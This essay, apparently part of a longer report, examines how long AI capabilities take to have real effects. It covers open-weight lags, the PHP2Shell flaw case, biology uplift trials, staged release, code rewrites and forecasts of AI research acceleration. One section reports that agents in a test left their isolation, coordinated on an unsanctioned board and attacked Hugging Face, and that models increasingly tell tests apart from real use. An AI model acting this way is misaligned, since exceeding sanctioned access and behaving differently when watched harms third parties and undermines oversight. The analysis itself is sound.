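Estimates of the buffer's length depend on which models an attacker could use. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight (downloadable) models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag by up to a year. Dan Wang estimates a lag of six to nine months for Chinese models, which now include the best open-weight ones. All of these lags are shorter than the "couple of years" that Toner thought a capability often took to get from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip.

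These figures come from general measures of ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. They also usually count from a model's public release, by which time its developer may have had it for months and so had more warning than outsiders. The buffer can also vanish because, as Toner notes, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, just as better prompts and harnesses have brought out other latent capabilities.

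Defenders can use this time for what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI that people already have, as distinct from changing the AI or who can get it. In the email example, a company could make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot fraudulent messages and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). People have adapted to other technologies this way. In Britain, speed limits and safety campaigns helped to cut pedestrian deaths without making cars any less capable.

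Toner's examples include helping power grid and water system operators rework their security, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Most of these take years. If defenders need two years to prepare and the buffer lasts nine months, people are exposed for the remaining fifteen months.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case shows how long each step can take. Roughly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server.

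| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First signs of the main flaw to a working attack | 2024 to 11 August 2026 | about two years |
| Start of the audit to a working attack | 30 July to 11 August | 12 days |
| Working attack to patch | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| First attempted attacks to patch | 17 to 21 October | 4 days |
| Patch to official confirmation of attacks | 21 to 28 October | 7 days at most |
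| Patch to protection of all servers | from 21 October | unfinished |

The first interval was long because nobody could show that the flaw was dangerous. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the flaw while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this a "structural failure".

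AI shortened the next step. Working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), the security firm Calif reported a working attack 12 days after beginning its audit on 30 July. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, one of the 2024 auditors says he had reported two problems in that part of the code and filed one as a crash. He thinks the difference two years later was that looking for flaws took less effort. Several teams found the attack within two weeks of each other, which suggests that a criminal group with similar tools could have found it too.

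Repair took about six times as long as discovery. Pearlman reports that the fix changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. AI helps the PHP team check and sort reports, but a person works on every patch. AI has also added to the team's work. Between July and mid-October, the team dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

Those 71 days were useful because the flaws stayed secret until almost the end. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The next morning, according to the foundation, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix before everyone else had it, which let attackers study the fix. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developers moved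 the release forward by one day. Somebody may have known about the flaws earlier, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October.

In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the episode with an older flaw in the internet's address system that also required many organisations to keep a secret and act together. She expects more such cases as people use AI to examine the same basic software.

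A patch protects only the servers that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, reports that active attacks on a comparable flaw in 2026 began less than two days after the patch. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15 percent, showed versions too old for the project to patch. The networking company Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

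Even so, the damage reported in October was limited. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Evidence of attacks on real targets came within days. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reported on 28 October that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers were using both flaws. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes six successful attacks seen by one security firm and a suspected Chinese campaign, reported by another firm, against servers linked to the US government. The attackers in that campaign used AI to help take control of 25 servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*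 (2026).

By December, security specialists were debating whether they had overreacted, a question *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses. Companies and governments had taken hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patch. The small number of successful attacks could mean that the response worked or that the flaws were hard to exploit on a large scale. If the attack had been easy to automate, large numbers of unpatched servers should have been compromised within days, whatever happened elsewhere. The lack of such reports in October suggests that difficulty was at least part of the reason, although break-ins often go unnoticed for months.

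The defenders' work also continued after the patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that on 19 November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October repair had left unfixed.

If open-weight models match Calif's tools three to nine months later, people using those models could find the PHP attack between November 2026 and May 2027. On that assumption, the patch arrived before they could find the attack, but by as little as three weeks, and many servers will still be unpatched when they can.

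### What slows attackers down

Attackers also face obstacles. In the suspected Chinese campaign, the PHP flaw let them run commands on a firewall but didn't give them full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux. They had also prepared separate settings for different versions of the firewall's software. Attackers have to repeat such work for each kind of target, although AI should reduce the effort.

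Biology involves more obstacles, because the work is physical. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This doesn't establish that the models would help, and trials with people have had more mixed results.

In a 2025 Anthropic trial that scored written plans, people with its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. A good plan does not guarantee success in a laboratory, though. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over several weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group.

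Those percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6. The trial used models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that AI didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers that year, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people who already have some training.

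### Dangers inside the developer

Some risks do not depend on adoption, because they arise before a model reaches any customer. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

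Outsiders get no adaptation buffer in such a case, because the first people to learn what the model can do may be its victims. Toner excludes loss of control over AI from her argument for a similar reason. She says people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Testing before release also gives less protection than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

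### Delaying release to gain time

Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back a model or by releasing it in stages, first to a few users and later to others. For example, from April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and vetted researchers access to Mythos so that they could look for flaws in widely used software. By May they had confirmed more than 1,500 critical flaws, of which almost 100 had patches, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

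At that pace, patching the 1,500 would take about two years, longer than any of the estimates of how far open models trail. The pace probably rose later, since repairs lag behind reports, but the early figures suggest that a shortage of people to write and check patches limited what defenders could do with their head start. More maintainers would have helped more than another month of delay. The PHP Foundation says it couldn't have put several people on the October repair full time without its funding.

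Delay has drawbacks. Bernardi and colleagues describe a trade-off between use and misuse, in which restrictions that hinder attackers usually hinder everyone else too. A model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to students and to scientists working on treatments. Staged release also lets the developer choose who gets protected first. A large software company may get early access while a small hospital's web supplier waits.

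The benefit also depends on other developers. If one company waits a year and a rival publishes an equally capable model's weights after three months, the buffer is three months. Theft or a leak can also end it early. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's Llama model online a week after the company began sharing them with researchers on request.

Governments could try to bind everyone, but this would be much more intrusive than a voluntary delay. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that nuclear controls have required treaties, inspections, diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though there is a scarce material to track. Toner accepts a delay of months or years before open release but opposes trying to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely. The case for a short delay is strongest when defenders have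 specific work to finish in that time, such as patching a list of known flaws.

Toner's other way to lengthen the buffer is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, which doesn't require withholding anything. Anthropic had some warning of this kind before Mythos, but a warning helps only if someone acts on it. PHP's security team saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024 but prioritized the repair only after seeing a working attack.

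## Whether AI will shorten its own delays

In the PHP case, AI sped up the search for flaws, but people still had to do the slow work of repairing them. Much of the disagreement about AI's future effects is over whether AI will soon do the slow work too. People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, and they had to persuade farmers to plant hybrid seed. An AI agent, by contrast, can write software, explain itself to new users and sometimes do a whole job, so it might remove some of the obstacles to its own use.

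### Two arguments about the pace of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for long delays in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. The argument goes roughly like this:

- AI is a general-purpose technology.
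- Better AI methods change the economy only after developers build products from them and people reorganise their work around those products.
- People, organisations and laws change at their own speed, which better models barely affect.
- So the transformation will take decades, even if models improve quickly.

People who expect short delays reply:

- AI will soon be able to do most of the work that people do on computers.
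- Much of what delays a technology is work of this kind, such as connecting software, cleaning data and training staff.
- AI can do that work itself, or replace the worker and make it unnecessary.
- So delays will shrink as AI improves.

Both sides accept that most of the work of adopting a technology is fitting it into firms. They disagree about whether that work consists mainly of tasks, which AI could take over, or of agreements between people, such as those about who is responsible for a mistake.

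One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Hospitals discover such errors by trying tools slowly and carefully. But a capable agent might have caught this error by checking the tool's inputs before anyone used it, so the example doesn't rule out that better AI would shorten the delay.

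The position has since changed on capability but not on pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect models to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it takes effect. They criticise the belief that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, which they find among both AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want to reform slow institutions, so in their view the length of the delay depends partly on political choices.

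### Writing the missing software

The best evidence that AI can supply what a technology lacks comes from software. Many firms can't easily use new tools because their old programs are hard to change, and programmers have long warned against rewriting such programs. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make" (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*).

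Software rewrites overran partly because the old program kept changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case, in which a team expects a rewrite to take nine months, but in that time colleagues add features to the old version that the new one must copy. Suppose each month of new features adds 0.4 months of rewriting. The nine months then become 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15. If AI makes the rewriting 30 times as fast, the job takes about nine days, and the old program barely changes in that time. The team finishes 49 times as fast, because the speed-up also removes most of the overrun.

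Two companies rewrote large programs this way in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving the tool, which runs JavaScript programs, to another programming language. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that GitHub did the same with the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot.

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot's runtime |
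|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,000 lines before the rewrite | more than 800,000 lines after it |
| Time with AI | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Estimated time without AI | a year for a small team | one to two years for a team |
| AI bill | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Speed-up | about 33 times | about 4 to 7 times |

GitHub's rewrite was probably slower partly because of how the company did it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub added the new code in 128 batches, with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), but he had a team supporting him, and the figure leaves out the team's pay.

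Bun's team relied more on automatic checks. According to Willison (2026), their test suite had a million assertions. When something went wrong, they fixed the process that generated the code instead of correcting the code by hand. A version of Anthropic's Claude Code released on 17 June already used the new Bun. It started 10 percent faster on Linux, and hardly anyone noticed any other change.

Both accounts come from companies with a stake in the result, because Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. The companies also made the estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. The rewrites were also unusually suitable for AI, since the old program showed exactly what the new one should do. A bank's 40-year-old payment system may have few tests and odd behaviour that some customers depend on. Agents could write tests by running the old and new systems side by side, but someone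 at the bank would still have to decide which oddities to keep.

### Laws, reorganisation, cost and small beginnings

Agents can work around some missing software connections, but not around laws such as the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues mention. Physical changes also take time. An agent can fill in the application for a new power line, but crews still have to build it.

The prospect of AI that does a whole job matters most for reorganisation. Early electric factories gained little by replacing the steam engine with a motor, partly because power was a small part of their costs. Labour is a much larger expense. In a firm where wages are 60 percent of costs, AI that did half of the work at half the price would cut total costs by 15 percent without any change to how the work is organised. The firm might then skip the redesign, or pay for it later with the savings.

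That would require AI that can take over a job completely, and none of the models in Epoch AI's tests met the standard for an employee on any task. Even if one did, some resistance would remain. The cutters in Sialkot opposed a better die because it cost them money, and an AI agent that explained it perfectly wouldn't have changed their pay. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence would not bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy". Organisations exist partly to settle disputes among people who want different things, and better information doesn't always settle them.

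New firms could bypass the resistance by competing with the old ones. But if AI-run newcomers started with 1 percent of a market and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubled every year, they would still need 6.6 years to win half of it.

Better models can lower the cost of liability by making fewer mistakes, and agents can check each other's work. But agents can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or a firm still has to accept responsibility.

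The delay caused by starting with few users is the easiest to shorten, because a developer can release a new capability to everyone who already uses its product.

### The limit set by the slowest work

The case for long delays has a simple mathematical form. If a share *s* of some work can't go any faster and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

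| Share that can't speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Kapoor and colleagues discuss how AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. If a new drug takes about four years to discover and eight to test and approve, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. They go on to ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance by simulating some of it on computers.

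The limit also applies to how long each drug takes, not to how many succeed. Regulators approve about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials. If AI chose candidates so well that three in ten succeeded, patients would get three times as many new drugs even if no trial ran faster.

*s* is not always fixed, either. A programmer reading the new Bun's roughly one million lines of code at 300 lines an hour (an assumed rate) would need 83 full-time weeks. If that reading had been essential, AI could not have shortened the project to less than 83 weeks. The team instead relied on tests for most of the checking. So a firm can sometimes remove the slow step altogether. The argument for long delays is strongest where nobody can find a substitute for a person, such as a judge, or for elapsed time, as in a trial of a drug's effects after five years.

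### Designing experiments in TasteVal

Running experiments seemed the hardest part of AI research to speed up, because faster programming doesn't help much if every idea has to wait for computer chips. But a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models pick experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. A person or a model acted as the researcher, describing experiments and interpreting the results. The same AI coding agent carried out all the experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. If the best expert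 needed 40 hours to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. If it keeps doubling every 3 months, it will reach about 37 a year after Opus 5.5's result, compared with about 4 at the older rate.

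Models reach an expert's result much sooner than they used to, but their lead over that result is growing no faster than before. Measured against the experts and ignoring chip time, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, which suits AI.

Deciding what to study is harder to test, and models do worse at it:

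- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. Models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.
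- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- In Kapoor and colleagues' own trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote.

Tests that score models on how well they agree with people would also penalise a model with better judgement than theirs. Still, the results are consistent with each other. Models are now very good at designing experiments for a question someone else has set, but weaker at finding questions themselves.

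### Why AI laboratories have almost no lag

An AI company can use a new model in its own research months before selling it. Much of that research is programming, which has few of the obstacles that delay AI elsewhere. The staff also know the model's weaknesses, don't have to win a customer's trust and rarely need a regulator's approval.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were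 improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, estimate from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If coding really ran eight times as fast and progress as a whole 1.7 times, Amdahl's law implies that 53 percent of the work hadn't sped up. If coding ran only three times as fast, the share would be 38 percent. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress grew with the square root of staff effort (an assumption), employees would have to be 2.9 times as productive to speed it up that much.

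METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion but notes that the acceleration is much less clear without Anthropic's unreleased models. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the published version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some acceleration seems likely, but outsiders can't check how much.

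### What a fast laboratory would mean for everyone else

If research speeds up and the rest of the economy doesn't, the gap between what models can do and what they are used for will widen. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls the extreme case a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough leads quickly to superintelligence. Governments and firms would then face superintelligence with much the same institutions as today. In the alternative, a "turbocharged economy", AI first spreads through many industries, and people learn to manage it by trial and error.

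Forethought thinks the silent case gets too much attention, because today's systems already seem close to transforming other areas and people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. But faster progress could also lengthen delays outside the laboratory, because firms would have more reason to wait for the next model. If capabilities arrived twice as fast, defenders would have to prepare for two dangerous capabilities in the time they used to have for one. Statistics on output and jobs would give little warning, since they would barely change before the models had changed completely.

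### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project's main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. In November 2026 all its forecasters put this as likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues compared several methods:

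| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in employees' productivity gains per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | late 2027 |
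| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gains | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures and would be wrong together if those were wrong. The forecasters' full model gives later dates when it must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Before METR's report, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR reported by November below 4 percent. Such a surprise could mean that the model was too cautious or that the measurement is too high, and they mostly concluded that the model was too cautious.

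The forecasters' record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dates that move by more than a year within months are not very reliable, although the recent changes have all been toward earlier dates.

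The condition about a deliberate slowdown may also fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI has endorsed a slower pace without giving details.

Sceptics give fewer dates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades, and Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of under 1 percent in ten years. The longest forecasts come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires economic deployment. The 69-year gap therefore mostly shows how much the answers depend on the wording, and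 is not an estimate of the delay between capability and impact. The survey also predates most of the progress described here.

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and of decades of slow change elsewhere could both be right, because they are about different events. The forecasters disagree about what happens after such a researcher exists. The AI Futures Project expects it to lead to AI that can do almost anything, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the same institutions that slowed every earlier model to slow it too.

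### Results that would favour each side

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that long timelines need revision: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The Bun rewrite came close to the first, though an engineer supervised it. The table lists other results that people could check by the end of 2028, with thresholds chosen here for illustration.

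| Result by the end of 2028 | If AI shortens its own delays | If human change sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate of the pace of progress at a leading laboratory | well above 3 times the old pace | about 2 times or less |
| Research papers that agents write without help | reviewers accept them about as often as people's | reviewers still reject most |
| Replacing an old bank or hospital system that has few tests | months | years |
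| Drug refills by AI where the law allows them | most clinics use it within two years | a few trial sites |
| American firms that use AI | well over half | half or fewer |
| Productivity gain over three years, which American executives put at 2.25% | several times as much | about that or less |

If laboratories progress quickly while banks, clinics and productivity change slowly, that would suggest Forethought's silent case is under way. If laboratories pause, METR's estimate will be of little use for judging what AI could have done. The bank systems and drug refills would still be informative, because firms could keep fitting existing models into their work.
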